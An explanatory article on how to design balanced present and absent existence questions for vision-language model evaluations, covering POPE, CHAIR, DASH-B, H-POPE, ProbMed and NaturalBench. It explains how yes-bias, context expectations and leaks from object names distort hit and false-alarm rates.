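# Designing balanced present and absent probes to separate perception from acquiescence in multimodal model evaluations

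## What existence questions can and cannot show

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, sound or video alongside text and, in most cases, replies in text. The most studied kind is the vision-language model, which joins an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers) to a large language model that writes the reply. As Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, developers train the two parts separately, connect them by training on images with captions, and then fine-tune the result on instructions about particular images. Before the parts are connected, the language model has already learned a great deal about which things usually appear together, such as refrigerators in kitchens and benches in parks.

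Models sometimes describe or affirm an object that the image does not contain, such as one typical of the scene. Researchers call this object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning system that described a woman talking on a phone as sitting on a bench, although the photograph showed no bench. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions for the paper's main set of images named at least one object that was not there.

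An existence question asks whether an object is in an image, for example, "Is there a bench in the image?" It is a present probe if the answer key lists the object as present and an absent probe if the key lists it as missing. A "yes" to a present probe is correct, but one such answer can't show whether the model perceived the object or just tends to say yes.

### Why evaluators turned from captions to questions

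The first widely used measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), scored captions. Rohrbach and colleagues built it on COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories. A program splits a model's caption into words, maps synonyms to the categories ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each object against the annotators' marks and against captions that people wrote for the same image. One version of the score is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and the other is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object.

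The weakness of measuring hallucination from captions is that the model decides what to mention, and how much. Li and colleagues gave five models two instructions that a person would treat as the same: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The models' perception was the same under both, but with the second, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 words to 99, and the share of its captions containing a hallucination rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. LLaVA's share rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Counting hallucinations per object mentioned does not solve the problem, since mPLUG-Owl's rate still doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%, and LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT switched order in the ranking. InstructBLIP's captions stayed at about eight words, and its results hardly changed.

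Matching words brings its own errors. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a mention of a chair because "seat" is on its synonym list, and that a model can get a perfect score by naming one object correctly and captioning every other image "A natural scene". Word matching can also mistake a mention of an object for a claim that it is present. For example, "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that any people are in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) found in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* that CHAIR counts about half of such mentions as hallucinations, so a developer could improve the score just by making a model hedge less.

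CHAIR's worst gap for separating perception from habit is that it cannot count the things a model failed to perceive. Captions are summaries, and leaving the refrigerator out of a caption is not the same as denying that there is one.

Li and colleagues instead proposed the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), in which the model answers one fixed yes-or-no question about one named object. The evaluator picks the object, the length of the reply no longer matters, and saying the object is absent counts as a denial.

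### Four outcomes, and a model that always says yes

Each reply to an existence question falls into one of four boxes.

| | Model reports the object | Model reports its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Present probe | hit | miss |
| Absent probe | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of present probes that are hits (called recall in information retrieval). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of absent probes that are false alarms. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F give everything in the table except the number of questions.

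Now take a model that answers yes to everything. On 100 present probes it makes 100 hits and scores 100%, exactly like a model with perfect sight. Add 100 absent probes and it makes 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 100 right out of 200, or 50%. Many benchmarks report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" replies that are right) and recall. Precision here is 50% and recall 100%, so

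F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%.

Accuracy and F1 both depend on the share of questions that are present probes. If that share is p, a model that always answers yes has accuracy p and F1 of 2p/(1 + p). With four present probes to every absent one, it scores 80% and 88.9%, which would look respectable. A set can also favor a model that always answers no. AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, has a group of existence questions to which the right answer is always no, as *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) notes, so such a model would get full marks on that group.

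Even on a balanced set, a model that guesses gets a higher F1 by saying yes more often. Suppose a model ignores the picture and says yes to a random share y of the questions. Its accuracy is 50% whatever y is, but its F1 is y/(y + 0.5), which is 50% if it says yes half the time and 66.7% if it always does. Li and colleagues made F1 their main score, so readers of POPE results should treat 66.7%, not 50%, as the floor.

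An F1 of exactly 66.67 can also indicate a bug in the evaluator's code. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, got that figure for InstructBLIP on all three versions of the benchmark because their program looked for the answer in the wrong part of the output. When the answer was read from the right part, the same model scored between 82 and 88.

### What POPE found in 2023, and since

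Li and colleagues took 500 COCO images with more than three annotated objects and wrote six questions per image, three about objects in it and three about objects not in it. That makes 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. They made three versions of the set, with absent objects chosen at random, because they were common in the collection, or because they often appeared with objects in the image. These are the results for random absent objects, in percent. The false-alarm rates (F) are calculated from the published recall (H) and yes-rates, since the yes-rate on a balanced set is the average of H and F.

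| Model (2023) | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 68.1 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 68.7 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 90.9 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 27.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 89.3 | 55.2 | 93.9 | 16.5 |

Three of the five models answered yes to between 95% and 100% of the questions, in this version and the other two. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, answered no only once in 3,000 questions. On present probes alone, these three models would have ranked highest.

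LLaVA was clearly using some information from the images, although its accuracy of 54% is close to chance. It answered no 139 times, and 136 of those answers were correct. Its strong tendency to answer yes hid this, because accuracy does not distinguish errors caused by that tendency from errors caused by failures of perception.

"Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models" also argues that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 scores on POPE ranged from 66.67 to 68.65 across four wordings of the question, while CHAIR scores ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 across four caption instructions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA was answering yes to nearly everything, and a model that does so scores about 66.7 under any wording.

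Newer models do not behave like this on POPE. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran nine more recent open-weight models on it and got accuracies of 79.5% to 88.5%. Yes-rates ranged from 37% to 69.5% depending on the model and the choice of absent objects, and several models now answer "no" more often than "yes".

LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the model in the table, still answers yes too often on some kinds of question. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested it on six sets of paired questions. On three of them, which mostly ask whether a caption fits an image, it answered yes more than 90% of the time, although only about half of the right answers were yes. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed version of the same model on POPE, where it answered yes to between 41% and 45% of the questions. A model's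 yes-rate therefore depends on the kind of question, and measuring it on simple objects does not establish it for anything else. Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 88.8% on POPE but 58.1% on questions that rest on a false premise about the image.

A model's score on existence questions is also a weak guide to what it will write when describing an image freely. Kaul and colleagues ranked eleven models by the hallucinations in their free descriptions and again by POPE, and the rank correlation was 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, but when asked whether there was one, it said yes and placed a man near it. Li and colleagues had reported that objects whose presence InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4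 denied almost never appeared in those models' captions (0 of 1,303 and 5 of 1,445). But short captions leave out most objects anyway, so this agreement is weak evidence that a model's answers predict its descriptions.

Balanced probes can also understate how often a model's yes is wrong in ordinary use, where almost everything one could name is absent from a given picture. Consider a model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and an image containing three of the 80 COCO categories. Asked about those three and three absent ones, the model will average 2.7 correct yeses and 0.3 wrong ones. Asked about all 80, it will average the same 2.7 correct yeses but 7.7 wrong ones, so about three out of four yeses will be wrong. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and they concluded that POPE underestimates hallucination. Another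 interpretation is that a balanced set is designed to compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, not to measure the number of false objects per image.

### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers identified acquiescence in people long before anyone put questions to machines. In a 1999 review of survey methods, Krosnick defined it as the tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion while 42% disagreed with its opposite, though the two answers express the same view. In seven other studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. People also answer factual yes/no questions correctly more often when the right answer is yes, and the 2023 models show the same pattern much more strongly.

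Researchers disagree about why people do this. Psychologists have tended to blame an agreeable personality, while sociologists have tended to blame deference to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick favours a third account, satisficing, in which people who lack the energy or ability to work out a good answer settle for a passable one, and agreeing is the easiest. He cites findings that people acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are tired, and when someone has encouraged them to guess. Fatigue and courtesy have no obvious counterpart in a vision-language model, but difficulty might. If it does, a model's habit of answering yes will show most where its perception is weakest, which is where an evaluator would most like to separate the two.

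Surveys usually correct for acquiescence with reverse-keyed items. On a sociability scale, for example, half the items are like "I enjoy socializing" and half are like "I don't enjoy socializing". A sociable person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale instead of at the sociable end.

In POPE, the object is present for half the questions and "yes" always means "present", whereas a reverse-keyed scale varies what "yes" means from question to question. These two kinds of balance detect different causes of a wrong "yes".

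### Causes of a wrong yes

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is weak perception. The object asked about may be small, blurred, or similar to something that is in the picture, so the model cannot tell whether it is present.

A model may also report an absent object because that object often appears in similar contexts. Rohrbach and colleagues show a caption that mentions a fork with a plate of broccoli, though the image contains no fork. A model trained to predict objects from the image alone predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model trained only on the wording of captions ranked fork first. They found that systems that hallucinated more also made more errors that matched the wording-only model's predictions. Li and colleagues found something similar in four of the 2023 models, where roughly half of the hallucinated objects in each image came from the ten most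 common categories in COCO.

A third cause is a low presence threshold. In signal detection theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. With a low threshold, a model can have good evidence and still report an object on a faint hint of one. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes this distinction for hallucination in general, where the same system may go wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it asserts too readily.

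Acquiescence in a model would be agreement with whatever the question proposes. An acquiescent model would say yes to both "Is there a bench?" and "Is the bench missing?" Answer-word preference is a pull towards a particular word, such as "yes", whatever the evaluator has said it means. The two are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that text models leaned towards the word "no" in English, whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

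On a balanced set where "yes" always means "present", each cause leaves the following trace.

| Cause | Effect on present probes | Effect on absent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perception | fewer hits | more false alarms |
| Expectation from context | more hits on typical objects | more false alarms on typical objects |
| Low presence threshold | more hits | more false alarms |
| Acquiescence | more hits | more false alarms |
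| Preference for the word "yes" | more hits | more false alarms |

Only the first row lowers the hit rate, and this is what balance buys. Imagine two models that each raise a false alarm on 30% of absent probes. One has a hit rate of 70% and the other of 97%. The first makes as many misses as false alarms, so it perceives poorly and leans neither way. The second perceives a good deal better and says yes too readily. From the absent probes alone they look identical, and so the present probes are needed even by an evaluator who cares only about hallucination. (The measures d′ and c turn this comparison into two numbers.)

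A high yes-rate does not by itself show acquiescence. Chan and colleagues describe the yes-bias as saying yes irrespective of the prompt, yet their own error analysis suggests that the model relied on a coarse impression of the input. When the false caption has the same words as the true one in a different order, a coarse impression fits both. A model could then say yes nine times in ten without any tendency to agree regardless of the input.

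Existence questions only partly reveal whether a model is relying on context. Context causes false alarms on some absent objects and not on others, so the evaluator's choice of objects determines whether the reliance shows. Context can also produce correct answers, since a model that has recognized only "kitchen" can say yes to a refrigerator and no to a giraffe and be right both times. Hong and Quan looked for answers that depend little on the image by replacing it with a black rectangle. In 18.6% of 9,000 trials, on a mix of tasks that included POPE questions, the model registered the blank image but its answer probabilities barely changed.

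The last three rows of the table are the same because a low threshold, a tendency to agree and a bias toward the word "yes" all raise both H and F. Every POPE question uses "yes" for "present", so asking more of them measures the combined effect more precisely but cannot separate the three causes.

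## Choosing which present and absent entities to ask about

The choice of objects determines how many questions a model could answer correctly without looking for the object, as it could with the giraffe in the kitchen, though no choice will separate those three causes. Benchmark builders have mostly worked on finding harder absent objects, but the present objects and the balance between the two need as much care.

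### POPE's three sets

In each version of POPE, Li and colleagues choose an image's three absent objects by a different rule:

- **Random:** any three of COCO's 80 categories that the annotators did not mark in the image.
- **Popular:** the three most common categories in the whole collection that this image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the three categories that most often appear alongside the objects in this image, among those it lacks.

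Suppose annotators marked an oven, a sink, a microwave and a bowl in a photograph of a kitchen. The questions might look like this.

| Set | Present probes | Absent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | oven, sink, bowl | giraffe, surfboard, train |
| Popular | oven, sink, bowl | person, chair, car |
| Adversarial | oven, sink, bowl | refrigerator, bottle, cup |

The popular and adversarial lists can overlap, since an object that is common everywhere also appears often beside an oven.

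The two harder rules are based on a guess about what the models learned in training. Developers had built much of the instruction data for the 2023 models from COCO, so Li and colleagues expected the models to have learned which objects were most common in it and which often appeared together. The errors fit this guess. In photographs containing a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with one.

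Every row of the table uses the same present probes because all three sets share 500 images and 1,500 present probes, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*. Their counts for more recent models show the effect of this overlap.

| Model | Hits, every set (of 1,500) | False alarms, random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 1,160 | 11 | 49 | 78 |
| Ovis2-8B | 1,290 | 22 | 74 | 132 |
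| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 1,368 | 88 | 176 | 328 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 1,439 | 107 | 319 | 506 |

Any drop in accuracy from the random set to the adversarial set comes entirely from additional false alarms, so it gives no information about misses. An average over the three sets covers 9,000 questions, but its hit rate is based on only 1,500.

The choice of set also changes which model looks best. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has the highest hit rate of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. It ranks third by F1 on the random set, where false alarms are rare, and last on the adversarial set.

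POPE doesn't choose present objects by how well they fit the scene, and most objects in a photograph do fit it. On the random set, a model that relies on context alone will therefore tend to answer correctly about both present and absent objects. The adversarial set reveals this reliance only through its questions about absent objects. POPE also needs questions chosen to cover present objects in unlikely places, which such a model would overlook.

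*CDH-Bench* (2026) tests something close to this, with questions about attributes, counts and relations in pictures that defy common sense. GPT-5.4 answered 63.7% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on those pictures and 93.3% on ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% on the pictures that defy common sense and 87.7% on ordinary ones. Recent models evidently differ greatly in how much they rely on expectation, and a set of typical present objects would not reveal this difference.

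### Searching for images that fool a model

POPE starts from a photograph and looks for objects that a model is likely to get wrong, whereas *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) starts from an object and looks for photographs in which a model wrongly reports it. The DASH search has four steps.

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it.
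2. An image generator turns each description into a picture. The program adjusts the generator's input to make the vision-language model say yes while a separate object detector finds nothing.
3. The program uses each picture to retrieve 20 similar real photographs from ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images. It keeps those that fool the model and that the detector passes as free of the object.
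4. It retrieves 50 close neighbors of each surviving photograph, to check that the error is systematic and not a fluke.

Across 380 objects and three models, the search and a simpler version that uses the written descriptions directly found more than 950,000 such images in total. Co-occurrence would predict some of the errors, such as reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on an empty mountainside. It would not predict others, such as PaliGemma reporting sausages in photographs of baobab trees, so an evaluator working from a list of objects that go together would not have thought to ask about them.

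These results seem to conflict with POPE, in which Li and colleagues found that models hallucinate common objects most. Augustin and colleagues found the most errors for rare objects. Both findings can be true. COCO's 80 categories are all fairly familiar, and a model may well guess the most common of them. DASH includes objects that rarely appear in a model's training data, and a model with only a vague idea of what a ptarmigan looks like can wrongly report one in many images of mountainsides.

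To build the DASH-B benchmark, Augustin and colleagues kept images in which two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, also reported an object that wasn't there. Two people checked that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images covering 70 objects, and for each object the researchers added an equal number of photographs that contain it. The table gives some results in percent, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published correct-rejection rates.

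| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | DASH-B hit rate | DASH-B false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 23.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6 | 77.5 | 97.8 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | 75.1 | 90.1 | 39.8 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 88.8 | 68.9 | 96.8 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 88.0 | 65.2 | 93.4 | 63.0 |

(GPT-4o-mini's POPE score deserves little weight, because it gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the images.)

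GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, still tops Augustin and colleagues' DASH-B leaderboard. The newer scores in *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) are no better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.6% on DASH-B, InternVL3.5-8B scored 68.3%, and InternVL3.5-14B scored 55.8%, which is not far above chance. On POPE, the same three models scored 86.4%, 88.6% and 89.5%, so the two benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

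DASH-B's false-alarm rates do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use, because every absent image was chosen because it fooled several models. This selection also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B would get every absent probe wrong by construction, and closely related models probably score worse too. GPT-4o-mini may lead partly because it has little in common with the models used in the search.

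### Attributes, longer descriptions and medical findings

An evaluator can choose absent properties in much the same way as absent objects. In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) first ask whether an object is in the image and, if it is, then ask about its color, material or shape, with equal numbers of true and false attributes. They sample the false attributes using POPE's three rules and a fourth that takes an attribute from another object in the image. For example, if a green tree stands beside a road sign that isn't green, they ask whether the sign is green. A model that detects the color and the sign but not which object is green will say yes.

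Attributes were harder than objects for two of the three models. With random sampling, InstructBLIP's accuracy was 85.8% on objects and 72.2% on attributes, and LLaVA's was 80.9% and 66.6%. Pham and Schott report that borrowed attributes were the hardest for every model, but in their overall scores this is true only for InstructBLIP. LLaVA did slightly worse with attributes chosen by co-occurrence than with borrowed ones.

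The models' tendency to answer yes also changed with the type of question. For example, InstructBLIP answered yes to 55% of the random set's object questions but only 37% of its attribute questions. Pooling the two types would give a yes-rate of 43% and hide this difference.

Attributes need more care than objects, because the false attribute has to be incompatible with the true one. In one of H-POPE's examples, the answer key lists a fence as both iron and metal. The model replied that the fence was metal, not iron, and the key counts that as a miss.

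Xiao and colleagues put a single error in increasingly detailed descriptions. InternVL3.5-14B correctly rejected about 80% of the false questions when they named one object, but only about 20% when they also included several true attributes and relations. Because the correct answer was always no, the experiment can't show whether the model missed the error or tends to agree with long, mostly true descriptions.

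The main FINER benchmarks do better because they pair each false question with a true one, offer five answers to each, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Random guessing therefore scores 4%. InternVL3.5-14B scored 74.5% when the questions listed objects and 47.0% when they listed relations.

In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) built the ProbMed set from 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They paired each true statement about a scan, such as the organ shown or a finding and its position, with a false one naming a different organ, finding or position. They call the pairs adversarial, but they picked the false entities at random, so the sampling is closer to POPE's random set.

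ProbMed's main score counts a category as correct for an image only if the model answers every question in it correctly. GPT-4o averaged 76.3% on single questions but 55.6% under this stricter rule. On medical findings it scored 29.3%, below the 35.7% expected from random guessing.

A model that perceives something can still score worse than random under strict scoring, which requires correct answers to both halves of a pair. A model that flips a coin for each question gets both halves right a quarter of the time, while a model that always says yes never does. On findings in brain CT scans, GPT-4o answered 68.8% of single questions correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but its strict score of 35.9% was practically the same as a guesser's 35.3%. It could tell real findings from false ones to some extent, but it also tended to give the same answer to both halves of a pair.

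### When the present objects are easier than the absent ones

DASH-B includes its absent images because they fool models. For the present images, a person checked that each object was "clearly contained". The absent images are therefore hard and the present images easy, which can make a model look biased when it isn't.

Suppose a model's evidence for an object varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports the object whenever the evidence exceeds 1. This threshold is fixed, but the average evidence depends on the kind of probe.

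| Kind of probe | Average evidence | Share reported as present |
|---|---|---|
| Large present object | 3 | 97.7% |
| Small present object | 2 | 84.1% |
| Plausible absent object | 1 | 50.0% |
| Implausible absent object | −1 | 2.3% |

An evaluator who combines large present objects with plausible absent ones will find 2% misses and 50% false alarms, and conclude that the model answers yes too often. If the evaluator instead uses small present objects and implausible absent ones, they will find 16% misses and 2% false alarms, and conclude that the same model doesn't answer yes often enough.

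Ovis2-8B shows almost this pattern. On POPE's random set, it missed 14.0% of present objects and raised false alarms on 1.5% of absent ones. On DASH-B, it missed 2.0% and raised false alarms on 55.2%. The question wording differs slightly between the two benchmarks, and errors in POPE's labels account for some of the misses, but the choice of pictures probably explains most of the reversal.

Easy present probes can also hide a drop in a model's hit rate on harder images. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma to answer no to images from their search and yes to pictures in which the object was prominent. Its hit rate on ImageNet photographs stayed at 90.0%. On Objects365, where objects are often small, it fell from 69.0% to 56.6%, a drop that a test containing only prominent objects would probably have missed. When the researchers used Objects365's own photographs as the positive examples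 for its categories, the hit rate there rose to 73.0%.

The remedy is to look for difficult present objects (small, partly hidden, in the background, or out of place) as deliberately as for difficult absent ones. Augustin and colleagues tried reversing their search, using descriptions of crowded scenes with the object off to one side. The object detector made more mistakes on this task, so people would have to check the results. Recording each object's size and reporting hit rates separately for small and large objects also helps. Some evaluators edit the object out of the original photograph, as in POPEv2, so that little else differs between the present and absent cases.

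### When the name gives away the answer

A set can contain equal numbers of present and absent probes and still be easy to answer without looking at the images. Here is a toy set of 400 questions about four objects.

| Object | Present probes | Absent probes | Best guess from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 10 | yes |
| Cup | 70 | 30 | yes |
| Toaster | 30 | 70 | no |
| Hair dryer | 10 | 90 | no |
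| Total | 200 | 200 | |

A model that follows the last column without seeing any pictures gets 90 + 70 + 70 + 90 = 320 answers right, or 80%. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, which would look like decent perception. It could do this without having seen the test before, using only the fact that photographs contain more people than hair dryers.

POPE's sampling rules create such leaks. In the random set, categories appear as present probes about as often as they appear in photographs, but rare and common categories are about equally likely to be picked as absent probes. "Person" will therefore mostly be a present probe and "hair dryer" mostly an absent one.

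In the popular set, by contrast, absent objects come only from the most common categories, so a question about a less common object, such as a zebra, gives away that the object is present. A general-purpose model is unlikely to guess this rule, but one trained on questions generated the same way could learn it.

The remedy is to balance each entity separately, so that every object is present in half of its images and absent from the other half. If each row of the toy table were 50 and 50, any rule based on the name alone would have equal hit and false-alarm rates and an accuracy of exactly 50%. In practice, the evaluator chooses the object first and then finds the images. For "refrigerator", an evaluator might collect 20 kitchens with one and 20 without, then five unlikely places with one and five similar places without. Each kind of scene needs its own balance because if all the refrigerators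 were in kitchens and all the absent probes showed streets, a model could answer correctly just by recognizing the kitchen.

DASH-B balances its 70 objects in this way, with between 3 and 50 images that lack each object and the same number that contain it. The source of an image may still reveal the answer. The images without the object came from a web collection and those with it from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so a model could in principle learn to tell the sources apart.

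ProbMed has too many entities to balance individually. Its 548 chest CT scans alone involve 727 different conditions, so most names can appear only a few times. ProbMed draws true and false entities from the same pool of names, which should prevent a large overall leak but does not balance individual names.

A blind baseline checks whether the question text leaks the answers. The simplest version asks the model the questions without the image. On a balanced set of 3,000 questions, a score more than about two percentage points from 50% is unlikely to occur by chance.

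However, a score of 50% without the image does not show that the probe set is free of leaks, because a model may say yes to everything or refuse to answer, and so fail to use a leak that exists. A safer test uses no vision-language model. The evaluator counts how often each name is a present probe in one half of the images, uses those counts to predict the answers in the other half, and checks whether the predictions beat 50%. The evaluator can test the images for leaks in the same way, by training a simple classifier to predict "present" or "absent" from the image alone.

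### How many absent probes to include

The ratio of present to absent probes does not affect the underlying hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it does affect how precisely they are estimated. If a model answers 80% of each kind of probe correctly, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 2.5 percentage points with 500 probes of each kind, and 4.2 points with 900 present and 100 absent. Equal numbers also make accuracy and yes-rates easy to interpret. An evaluator can add several kinds of absent object and report a separate false-alarm rate for each.

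In a long conversation, the ratio of present to absent entities, or the model's own earlier answers, might influence its later ones. Pham and Schott got similar results whether they asked their questions in sequence or one at a time, but asking each question in a fresh conversation rules out this influence.

Some sets contain only absent entities. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write 29,500 questions whose correct answer is a word like "none" or "nobody". A question might ask who is sitting on an empty bench. All ten models they tested scored below 10%.

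A model that scores low on NOPE may have perceived a person who isn't there, or it may have accepted the question's assumption that somebody is sitting on the bench. The models also had little practice in giving answers like "none", which make up only about 0.4% of the existing question-answering data that Lovenia and colleagues examined. However, a model that answered "none" to every question would score 100%.

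For comparison, Lovenia and colleagues also tested the models on a similar number of ordinary questions. These came mostly from other datasets and were about other things, so they measure general competence rather than the hit rate for the same entities. An evaluator would need that hit rate to tell better perception from greater caution.

In the DASH study, Augustin and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model. On images that the generator-based search had found for PaliGemma, the false-alarm rate was 43% for the Vicuna version, 23% for the Mistral version and 22% for the Llama version. On ordinary photographs that contained the object, their hit rates were 87%, 83% and 81%, respectively. The versions with fewer false alarms also missed more objects, so a lower readiness to say yes may explain part of their advantage.

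### Saturated sets and familiar images

On POPE's random set, the 17 models tested by Neuhaus and Hein each raised between 10 and 107 false alarms on 1,500 absent probes. At the low end, the models' ranking depends on a handful of questions, and errors in the answer key matter as much as errors by the model. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the set's absent probes are saturated and recommend running DASH-B alongside POPE.

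Researchers still use POPE as a standard test of new methods. *Beyond Logits* (2026), for example, evaluates on more than 20,000 POPE questions about images from COCO and two other collections. The random set remains useful for detecting a model that says yes to everything, but a small gain on it is weak evidence of better perception.

Harder questions leave more room to compare models. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) asks about objects across several images, and the 29 models tested averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%.

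A high score can also come from training on similar images or questions. COCO has been public since 2014, and its images are widely used in training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) shows how much training on the question format can raise scores. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned on about 160,000 POPE-style questions about COCO images, its accuracy on the popular set rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. When it was trained instead on general instructions and descriptions that pick out objects in COCO images, it scored 86.3%.

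More training on COCO images was therefore not enough to raise the score, but training on the same kind of question about the same 80 categories helped. The model may have become better at perceiving those objects, but it may also have learned which names tend to go with "yes", or how COCO's annotators apply their labels. We can't determine which from the accuracy figure.

Training on a question format can change a model's answers to one particular wording. PaliGemma's developers had trained it to answer existence questions about another image collection. On the images that DASH had found to fool PaliGemma, the model said yes 71.6% of the time on average across 11 wordings, but only 31% of the time when the question resembled those in its training. An evaluator who used that wording would have concluded that the model was much less prone to false alarms.

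Developers can reduce the problem by keeping test images out of training, as Xiao and colleagues did when they excluded COCO from their fine-tuning data. Evaluators usually can't check whether a developer has done this, but they can apply the same selection rules to new photographs that they keep private, then compare the hit and false-alarm rates with those on the public set. If a model does much better on the public images, and the new ones are no harder for people, familiarity is the likely reason.

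## Asking one question about matched images

Making each object present in half of its probes and absent in the other half stops a model from scoring well across a whole set by guessing from object names. Matched images apply the same control to each question. The evaluator finds or makes two images that are as alike as possible, except that only one contains the entity, and asks the same question about both. A model that answers from the question text alone will give the same answer both times and be wrong once.

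### From balanced questions to matched images

The idea came from visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. In VQAv1, a large early collection, the answer to questions starting with "Do you see a..." was yes 87% of the time (*NaturalBench*, 2024). *Yin and Yang* (2015) addressed this imbalance for clip-art scenes by adding a second, closely related scene for nearly every yes-or-no question, so that the answer was yes for one scene and no for the other. Goyal and others extended the approach to photographs in 2017 with VQAv2. For each question, people looked through up to 24 similar photographs for one that changed the answer.

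MME, a widely used benchmark from 2023, instead asks two questions about one image, such as "Does this artwork exist in the form of painting?" and the same question with "sculpture". One answer is yes and the other is no, but a model can guess which is which from the wording. According to *NaturalBench*, the answer to the painting question is yes 97.5% of the time, and when the question contains "furniture" the answer is always no.

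VideoHallucer, a 2024 benchmark for models that take video, also varies the question. It pairs a basic question with one that contains something false, and a model has to answer both correctly.

NaturalBench measured such leaks by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, without images, on half of the questions and answers from each of six benchmarks, including MME. GPT-3.5 then scored well above chance on the other half, and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the images. The same training on NaturalBench's own questions gave it no advantage.

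### Natural pairs

NaturalBench uses two photographs and two questions, with the answers arranged like this:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | no |
| Question 2 | no | yes |

Each question is asked about one image for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no, as in VQAv2. Each image also has one question answered yes and one answered no, as in MME, so neither the text alone nor the image alone predicts the answer.

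The researchers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs in which an image-matching model such as CLIP assigns one photograph the other's caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the two captions. Two people answered each question for each photograph, with "Unanswerable" as a third option, and the researchers kept only the cases on which both agreed. This step removed questions such as "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", for which the answer was yes in both photographs. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 image-question combinations, 5,800 of them yes-or-no.

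Natural pairs contain no traces of editing, but the two photographs usually differ in more than one way, so a model may still answer by recognizing the scene. As with DASH-B, the selection may also disadvantage some models, because many of the tested models have a CLIP image encoder.

These are some of the results, in percent.

| | Single answers right | Same question, both images right | Same image, both questions right | All four right |
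|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
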